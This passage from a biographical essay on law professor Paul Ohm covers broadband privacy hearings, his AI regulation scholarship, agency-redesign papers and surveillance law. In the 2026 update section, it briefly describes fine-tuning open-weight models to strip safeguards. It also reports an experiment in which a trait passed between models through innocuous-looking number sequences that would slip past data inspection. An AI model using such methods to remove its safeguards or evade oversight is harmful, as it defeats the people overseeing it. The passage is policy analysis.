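Leibowitz had hired Ohm at the FTC and called him one of the most creative lawyers he had worked with, but he disagreed with Ohm about almost everything in the proposal. He said that a phone's browser, operating system and manufacturer might all collect the same information as the ISP, and that a customer would expect the same protection from each. He wanted opt-in consent only for sensitive data, as the FTC had recommended in 2012. He also counted more than 25 places where the FTC's comment on the proposal raised concerns. Anna Eshoo, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that the comment generally supported what the FCC was trying to do.

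Ohm objected that someone would have to decide which data was sensitive. He asked the House to imagine a doctor who sorted each remark during an appointment and sold a drug company the ones that seemed harmless. Health privacy law does not work this way, and he did not think broadband privacy law should either. An ISP might also have to inspect its customers' traffic to sort it.

Opponents had stronger arguments about the economic effects. Leibowitz described a family of four living on $40,000 a year that wanted to accept a $250 annual discount in return for data, an offer he said the proposal would forbid. Brake had a similar worry about free Wi-Fi paid for by targeted advertisements. Ohm answered in general terms that the proposal banned nothing and only changed the kind of consent required, but he did not address the discount at the hearing. Brake also disputed Ohm's figures on choice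 of provider, which counted only connections of at least 25 megabits per second. He said about 78 percent of people could choose between two fixed providers at 10 megabits.

Ohm said it was good to have "two privacy cops on the beat." Leibowitz pointed out that the FCC's decision had stopped the FTC from policing ISPs. Ohm's phrase was accurate for the internet as a whole, but broadband service had mostly one regulator.

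Most of the Senate witnesses were also against him. The Senate Commerce Committee's *How Will the FCC’s Proposed Privacy Regulations Affect Consumers and Competition?* (2016) lists Leibowitz again, along with two industry executives and Peter Swire, a law professor whose work on encryption the opponents had cited. The American Cable Association's *In Senate Testimony, ACA's Polka Urges FCC To Embrace FTC's Time-Tested Approach* (2016) reported that Matthew Polka, who represented smaller cable companies, said the rules would burden them and discourage investment without doing much for consumers. Ohm thought American privacy law was deficient, but Dean Garfield of the Information Technology Industry Council called it "distinct, but not deficient," according to IAPP's *Testimony on privacy rules alternately calls FCC wise, inexperienced*.

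In the Senate, Ohm spent more time on the claim that the rules would confuse people. He considered a single default, "no unexpected uses of your information," much simpler than the existing system of "notice and choice," under which companies publish privacy policies and customers decide whether to accept them. He wrote that this system rested on the "fiction" that people read the policies, and cited an estimate by Cranor and a colleague that an average person would need 244 hours a year to read them all.

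A month earlier he had told the House almost the opposite, saying that notice and choice was "not just a legal fiction" and that he had faith in consumers. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, although he may have meant that people choose well when asked a clear question. His position had similarly changed since 2014, when he preferred flexible standards to prescriptive rules. In 2016 he explained that the FTC provides a minimum level of protection everywhere, while Congress adds stricter rules for industries that pose special risks, such as medicine, credit reporting and telecommunications.

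The FCC adopted its rules in October 2016 and partly followed the FTC's advice. It required opt-in consent only for sensitive information but classed web browsing history as sensitive, so Ohm's side won the point that mattered most to him. Congress then voted to repeal the rules, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2017. The FCC may not issue substantially similar rules without new legislation. In December 2017 the FCC also voted to reverse its decision on common carriers, which returned ISPs to the FTC's authority.

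### The Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking

The Obama White House also appointed Ohm to the US Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking in 2016. Congress had created the temporary, fifteen-member commission to study how the government could use its own records to find out which programs work, while protecting the privacy of the people in those records. Another member was Latanya Sweeney, whose identification of Governor Weld was Ohm's main example in "Broken Promises of Privacy."

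The commission's 2017 report recommended a National Secure Data Service, which would temporarily link records from different agencies for approved projects without building a permanent central database. This resembles the medical research plan in Ohm's article, though the recommendation came from the whole commission.

### Computer Programming for Lawyers

Ohm has kept writing code as a law professor, as he urged others to do in 2009. Georgetown Law says he writes thousands of lines of Python a year and has taught the language to hundreds of its law students who had no earlier experience.

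Most of them learned it in "Computer Programming for Lawyers," a three-credit course that he created with the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle. The two first taught it together in spring 2016. According to the part of the syllabus that Durusau (2016) reproduced in *Computer Programming for Lawyers*, lawyers in every specialty have to organize large amounts of text, such as cases, statutes and contracts. A short program can do some of this work much faster, for example by finding every contract in a large folder that lacks a particular clause. The course was also meant to explain technical ideas that come up in disputes over privacy, antitrust, discrimination and criminal procedure.

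Students complete a graded problem set every week. This is unusual in American law schools, where a final exam often decides most of the grade. Ohm and Frankle had both studied programming in college and thought the weekly work was essential. On the course blog, Ohm describes the problems as "quite tricky, full of small details and annoying little edge cases." An edge case is an unusual input that breaks an otherwise working program, such as a date in an unexpected format. Lawyers who draft contracts have to look for the same kind of exception.

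The founders could not find a suitable textbook, so they began writing one. In spring 2018 Ohm added an intermediate course, with assignments that included a rock, paper, scissors competition modeled on online contests between computer programs. Around 2021 he planned to move most of the classwork to Replit, a service that runs programs in a web browser, so beginners would not have to install the software themselves.

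Readers of the blog often asked why lawyers should not simply hire programmers. Ohm's first answer was that trained programmers are expensive, and many earn more than new lawyers. This argument is weaker now that AI models can write a short Python program from a description in English. But a lawyer still has to notice that a program would help, describe the task exactly and check the result. The course's second aim also does not depend on who writes the code.

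He was also asked why students could not take a programming class elsewhere in the university. He thought that might suit some of them very well. His own course drew its examples from legal practice, but it was expensive to start and needed many assistants. It also needed an instructor who knew both law and programming, and few schools have one. Ohm shared his materials with other law schools, and some now offer similar courses.

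### Administration, the Institute and the Center

Ohm has spent much of his time at Georgetown on administration. He had already been associate dean for academic affairs at Colorado, and he held the same post at Georgetown from August 2018 to July 2021, according to the legal directory Justia. When the pandemic closed classrooms in 2020, he oversaw the law school's move to online and then hybrid teaching. Georgetown gave him its Steven Goldberg Faculty Service Award for this work.

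In July 2020 he became the law school's first Chief Data Officer, a position he still holds. Justia also lists him as associate dean for the registrar's office from August 2021, but his current faculty page does not.

Ohm is a faculty director of two Georgetown organizations. The Institute for Technology Law and Policy supports the law school's teaching and research on technology law in general. The Center on Privacy and Technology is a think tank that focuses on surveillance and the communities it affects, and is well known for a 2016 report on police use of face recognition, which Frankle helped write. Ohm already had the title of faculty director when he testified that year, though he spoke for himself and not the Center. A page on the Center's Georgetown Law site lists him as a "faculty advisor," which suggests a less hands-on role.

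Ohm also sits on the steering committee of the university's Tech & Society Initiative. In 2026 he published policy papers with Julie Cohen and other colleagues on how to redesign regulatory agencies.

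## Writing on artificial intelligence, regulation and surveillance, 2017–2026

Ohm began writing about machine learning soon after the broadband dispute. In "Playing with the Data" (2017), he and David Lehr argued that legal scholars paid too much attention to finished systems and too little to how people build them. Before a program can score loan applicants, someone has to define the problem, collect and clean the data, choose a type of model and train it. Lehr and Ohm called this work "playing with the data" and split it into seven steps, with the running system as an eighth. Unfairness can enter at any step. For example, if an analyst fills in missing incomes with a careless guess, the program may underrate applicants who left their income blank, and a lawyer who studies only the scores may never find the cause.

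In July 2023 Ohm took part in a workshop in Honolulu for computer scientists and lawyers. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists him as a contributor, though contributors did not necessarily endorse everything in it. The two professions turned out to use some words differently. Lawyers assumed "pre-training" meant preparing the data before training, whereas engineers use it for the first, general phase of training.

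Ohm taught a course on AI law at Georgetown that autumn, and it grew into a book with two other law professors, *Artificial Intelligence Law, a Casebook* (Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst, 2024). In it, they considered the field developed enough for an ordinary lecture course with a final exam.

### Four ways to shape a model

Ohm (2024), in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, explained to lawyers and policymakers how people control what a generative AI model produces. He described four stages:

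- Pretraining: Engineers train a large neural network on an enormous collection of text or images. The resulting "base model" can write fluently, but it will also produce racist speech or advice on building weapons.
- Fine-tuning: Engineers train the base model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. They may show it good answers, or have people rate its answers and train it to produce more like the best ones. OpenAI used fine-tuning to turn a program that predicted the next word into a chatbot.
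- In-context learning: A user changes the model's answers by wording the prompt differently or adding examples to it.
- Filtering: Separate software blocks or rewrites prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user.

The stages differ greatly in cost, access and permanence. Ohm's 2024 comparison came to roughly this:

| Stage | Cost | Who can do it | How long the change lasts |
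|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, or more | The richest technology companies and countries | Permanent part of the model |
| Fine-tuning | A few dollars to millions | Anyone with a pretrained model, data and some skill | Permanent part of the new version |
| In-context learning | Almost nothing | Any user | One session |
| Filtering | Varies widely | Whoever runs the service | Until someone removes the filter |

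Ohm calculated how cheap fine-tuning could be. At the time, OpenAI charged $0.008 per 1,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so training on 10,000 sentences of 100 tokens each would cost $8. That covers one pass through the data. OpenAI's own example used three, which would cost $24. The examples can cost far more, especially if experts in subjects such as bioweapons have to write or grade them.

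Ohm thought law should usually aim at fine-tuning. Pretraining is too expensive to repeat whenever a court or regulator finds a problem, and engineers cannot reliably pick the bad examples out of billions of documents. Google once tried to clean a large collection of web pages by deleting every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, which disproportionately removed pages about LGBTQ topics. In fine-tuning, a few hundred good examples may be enough, and engineers can test the result and try again. The change also stays in the model when someone copies it, whereas they can leave a filter behind.

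### One order, four remedies

Suppose a court orders a company to stop its chatbot from falsely accusing a man of fraud. To comply through pretraining, the company would have to find the documents that mention him, remove or correct them, and spend months training a new model. The new model might still generate the accusation, since it can combine a name and a crime that never appeared in the same training document.

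Fine-tuning would be much quicker. Engineers could write a few hundred questions about the man, pair them with accurate answers and train the existing model on them. But the model might still repeat the accusation when someone asks in an unexpected way. Ohm also warned that fine-tuning could have side effects, such as making the model worse at mathematics.

A user could tell the chatbot not to accuse the man, but this would protect him only in that user's session. The company could do better by adding the instruction to its "system prompt," the standing text that accompanies every conversation. Or it could install a filter that blocks any answer containing his name. The filter would have to catch nicknames and descriptions too, and it would block true statements along with false ones.

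For an order this narrow, the filter looks like the best first remedy, at least if the company runs the chatbot on its own servers. Ohm acknowledged that a filter can be more precise and "more demonstrably foolproof," but said little more about it. His case for fine-tuning is stronger for broad aims, such as making a model more polite or less racist, which no list of forbidden words can achieve.

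Ohm made some exceptions. Fine-tuning would give no remedy to copyright owners who object to the use of their work in pretraining, or to Europeans who bring similar claims under data protection law. Some studies suggested that leaving biased material in the pretraining data made the bias easier to remove later, while others found that addressing it early had fewer side effects. Ohm expected a combination of early and late measures to work best. He also worried that a hands-off policy on pretraining would entrench the few companies that can afford to pretrain models.

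### The four stages in 2026

Ohm expected his framework to stay relevant for one to twenty years. He set two years as a realistic minimum, about as long as the European Union had taken to pass its AI Act. The framework has lasted that long because developers still pretrain a general model and then train it further.

Training after the base model has grown enormously since Ohm described fine-tuning largely as a way to tailor abilities that a model already had. Leading developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning to improve how models reason, write software and carry out long tasks. Ohm counted all training after the base model as fine-tuning, so by his definition much of a model's ability now comes from fine-tuning. That is a good reason for lawmakers to study it, but rules for fine-tuning could now cover a large part of AI development, which undermines the idea that they would be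 narrow and cheap.

Models now also act as agents that open files, run programs and use websites. A company can limit an agent's permissions, a control that fits none of the four stages well. Filtering comes closest, but the filters Ohm describes check words rather than actions.

Cheap fine-tuning also helps people who want to remove safeguards. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can override its earlier fine-tuning with further training. Ohm foresaw such an "arms race", but his contrast between removable filters and lasting fine-tuning is much weaker for these open models. Leaving dangerous technical material out of pretraining may offer longer protection, because a user would have to find the material and train the model on it.

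Inspecting the fine-tuning data may not be enough either. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to favor owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picked up the preference. The numbers never mentioned owls, so a regulator checking them for harmful content would find nothing wrong. The effect occurred only when both models shared the same base model.

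### "Toward Compliance Zero"

Ohm's next major essay on AI, *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), addressed the complaint that regulation costs too much. He predicted that AI would soon make compliance work so cheap that "we should consider most regulations to impose no compliance burden whatsoever." This burden included the paperwork and expert judgment needed to follow a rule, such as reading the law, assessing risks and writing reports, but not the cost of changing the conduct being regulated. If a law bans face recognition, for instance, the cost to the police of finding other ways to investigate does not count.

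He reasoned that most compliance work is legal work, usually of a more routine kind, and that studies had already found that language models helped people do legal tasks faster. He applied this to the EU's AI Act, which is as long as a typical novel and requires extensive records for "high-risk" systems. A model could summarize the act, analyze training data, draft the technical documents and even produce training videos for staff. He conceded that cybersecurity would still need human experts.

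He also cited a copyright case from Hamburg. LAION, a nonprofit, had compiled a list of billions of image addresses that AI developers used to find training data. German law permits copying for data mining unless the copyright owner opts out in a "machine readable" way. Websites usually do this with robots.txt, a small file that tells automated programs which pages to avoid. The owners had instead relied on terms of service written in ordinary prose. The court thought this could be enough, because language models can now read such terms. Software could not do this reliably a few years earlier. The court's remarks did not decide the case, which LAION won under an exception for scientific research.

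If Ohm is right, opponents of a rule will have to dispute whether it addresses a real problem and fits that problem, rather than object to the paperwork. Small companies would benefit as well as large ones. He also saw a danger that legislators might write rules so complex that only machines could follow them.

The essay's main weakness is that it leaves too much out of "compliance burden." Opponents of the broadband privacy rules complained largely about lost advertising and customer discounts, which cheaper paperwork would not have restored. Some compliance work also has to involve people. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) used four language models to estimate that a California bill on automated decisions could cost a company $2 million to $6 million over a decade, and it criticized the bill for assuming that human oversight always improves decisions. Ohm accepted that AI cannot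 fully automate a rule that requires people to consult or review one another. But he still wrote that the answer to whether a proposal is too burdensome "will always be 'no,'" and his survey of the AI Act omitted its requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems.

A company also remains responsible for what it tells a regulator, so someone has to check the work. Better models reduce the cost of checking but do not remove it. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor raised a related doubt in "AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper," a post they wrote with Justin Curl and published on their website in February 2026. In a Lawfare interview, Narayanan compared AI with the arrival of electricity in factories. Owners hoped for quick savings from replacing their steam engines, but the large gains came only after they reorganized the factories.

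Ohm replied to people who doubted that AI was good enough for routine compliance work. If it makes too many mistakes for that work, he wrote, it is dangerous enough to need regulation. This argument may justify rules for AI companies, but it does not address a bank or a chemical plant whose compliance costs have stayed high.

Other writers have developed the idea more cautiously. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* credits Ohm, and its two authors usually disagree about how much to regulate. In a longer paper, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) claim only that future systems will perform "many" compliance tasks cheaply if AI progresses as forecast, and they accept that a trade-off between safety and innovation may remain. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, think AI companies will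 realistically have to automate compliance, though they add that researchers have not yet specified exactly how.

### Catastrophic risk and "normal technology"

In June 2026 Ohm reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new scholarship. He had relied on Narayanan's Netflix research in 2010. The two computer scientists call AI a "normal technology," meaning that it may matter as much as electricity or the internet but society can handle it by ordinary means. They distinguish the invention of a capability from its use in products and its spread through society, which they expect to be slow. They also argue that laws written now to prevent a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, would probably address the wrong problems.

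Ohm's review contains his most direct statement on catastrophic risk. He thought people who expect AI to be unlike any earlier technology should have to prove it. They might be right, he wrote, "but I am not betting on it." He did not treat his doubt as a reason to leave AI unregulated, and noted that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

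He disagreed with them about remedies. He thought they relied too much on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and said too little about the concentration of power in a few companies. He wrote that the "obvious reason" AGI might cause runaway harm is that a small number of investors would profit from it, and he wanted to address that cause now.

Profit may well explain why a company would take reckless risks, but a public laboratory could also lose control of an AI system it did not understand. Ohm himself wrote in 2024 that computer scientists lacked a deep understanding of why large models work. The burden of proof also does not settle what to do about harm that nobody could reverse. Ohm made a similar point about linked databases in 2010, when he argued that punishment after the fact would come too late.

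The review is also in some tension with "Toward Compliance Zero." If AI spreads slowly because organizations are slow to change, compliance departments would probably be slow to change too.

### Redesigning the agencies

A month before the review, Ohm had co-authored a paper that was much more favorable to precaution. It is part of a series he writes with Julie Cohen, Nina-Simone Edwards and Meg Leta Jones. Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* describes the aim as a "complete overhaul" of the institutions that govern technology companies. The papers do not show who wrote which part.

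In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) want Congress to let agencies act before harm is certain. For instance, an agency could monitor the effects of social media on mental health, much as the Federal Reserve monitors the economy. When its indicators passed a threshold, it would identify the companies or technologies involved and require information from them. It could then order design changes or review new products before they went on sale. The law would favor precaution against rare, severe events, and courts would have to defer to the agency's reasonable reading of the evidence.

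In 2008 Ohm proposed an "anti-Precautionary Principle" for laws against hackers. That position is compatible with the 2026 paper if precaution makes more sense against companies with measurable effects on millions of people than against rare criminals of unknown skill. But the 2026 paper also recommends that regulators consider catastrophic risks that seem unlikely in models based on past events, which would seem to include AGI.

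In the paper, Cohen and colleagues propose a more technical plan for automated government decisions. Agencies would look for patterns across thousands of cases instead of having a person review each decision, as many proposals would, because reviewers often just defer to the computer. Experts would decide a sample of cases without seeing the computer's answers. If they found that a benefits program had given too little weight to some kind of evidence, the agency would have to rerun every affected case and reverse the wrongful denials, even for people who had never appealed. Programmers fix bugs in much the same way, by correcting the code and running it again.

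The paper proposes an Office of Government Integrity that would look for misuse of government computers and data. Its investigators could read other agencies' systems but not change them, could not see citizens' personal data, and would leave a permanent log of everything they did. These limits come partly from "least privilege," the security principle that users should have only the access they need.

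In *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (July 2026) argue that companies treat penalties as a cost of doing business. They propose that all but the smallest companies in the information economy keep "diff maps," named after a Unix program that lists the differences between two files. A diff map would show how a company's policies become code. If managers decide to ask users for consent before collecting their precise location, the map would record who decided what "consent" and "precise" meant and how engineers implemented those decisions.

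Agencies could also order a company to redesign a harmful product, in a process modeled on product recalls. The company would first propose a fix. If the agency rejected it and no acceptable plan followed, the agency could take the product off the market. Top executives in designated industries, which might include AI chatbots, would be personally liable for their companies' violations even if they did not know about them. Some investors could face charges too. Other managers would be liable only if they knew of a serious risk and helped create it, and a documented objection could be a defense.

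In 2014, Ohm told Congress to leave the FTC's powers largely as they were. The 2026 paper is much more critical of existing enforcement and concludes that the FTC's settlements have failed to discourage further violations. Between the two, large companies committed repeat offenses, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision weakened the agency's power to recover money. Ohm has consistently favored having more than one enforcer. In 2016 he praised having two, and the 2026 paper criticizes reliance on a "single cop on the beat."

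Cost is a problem for these plans, but the May paper largely sets it aside, along with possible conflicts with current law. The July paper admits that accurate diff maps will often be "complicated and expensive," less than a year after Ohm had called compliance "basically free." AI could probably draft much of a diff map from a company's code and documents, but only if employees had recorded their reasons honestly, and personal liability might discourage them from doing so. Banks in Britain must already name the managers responsible for particular functions, but Cohen and colleagues report that regulators there have rarely acted against individuals. Their proposal would add fines and bans from the industry, but regulators would still have to be willing to use them.

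### Superwarrants and *Chatrie*

Ohm has continued to write about government surveillance. In *Superwarrants*, published in the *Arizona Law Review* in 2026, he and the law professor Susan Freiwald argue that an ordinary search warrant is not enough when police use powerful new surveillance technology. The basic requirements for a warrant have not changed since the founding of the United States, but for at least sixty years courts have sometimes demanded more, such as limiting how long surveillance may last, making police filter out irrelevant data and allowing some methods only when necessary. Wiretap orders, which Ohm knew from CCIPS, include such protections.

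Ohm had expressed doubts about ordinary warrants before. TeachPrivacy quotes him calling the warrant and probable cause requirements "often quite toothless" and cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98 percent of applications. The median review took three minutes. A high approval rate could mean that police prepare their applications well, but three minutes is very little time to understand an unfamiliar technology. Extra requirements would help only if judges spent more time reviewing applications.

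*Chatrie v. United States* raised a similar problem. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its users' location records for phones that had been nearby. Google first provided records for 19 users without naming them. The police then asked for more about some of them, and finally for the identities of three, including Okello Chatrie. A trial judge found the warrant invalid but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. A federal appeals court upheld that result in 2025, and Chatrie took the case to the Supreme Court.

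Eight law professors filed a brief supporting him on March 2, 2026. Georgetown Law lists it among Ohm's court briefs, but the list does not show which ones he wrote and which he only signed. Restore the Fourth (2026), a civil liberties group, filed its own brief the same day. It began with English and colonial American hostility to general warrants, which allowed officials to search without a particular suspect or place in mind.

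The case also involved Ohm's older subject of anonymization, since withholding the 19 users' names at the first stage gave them only limited protection.
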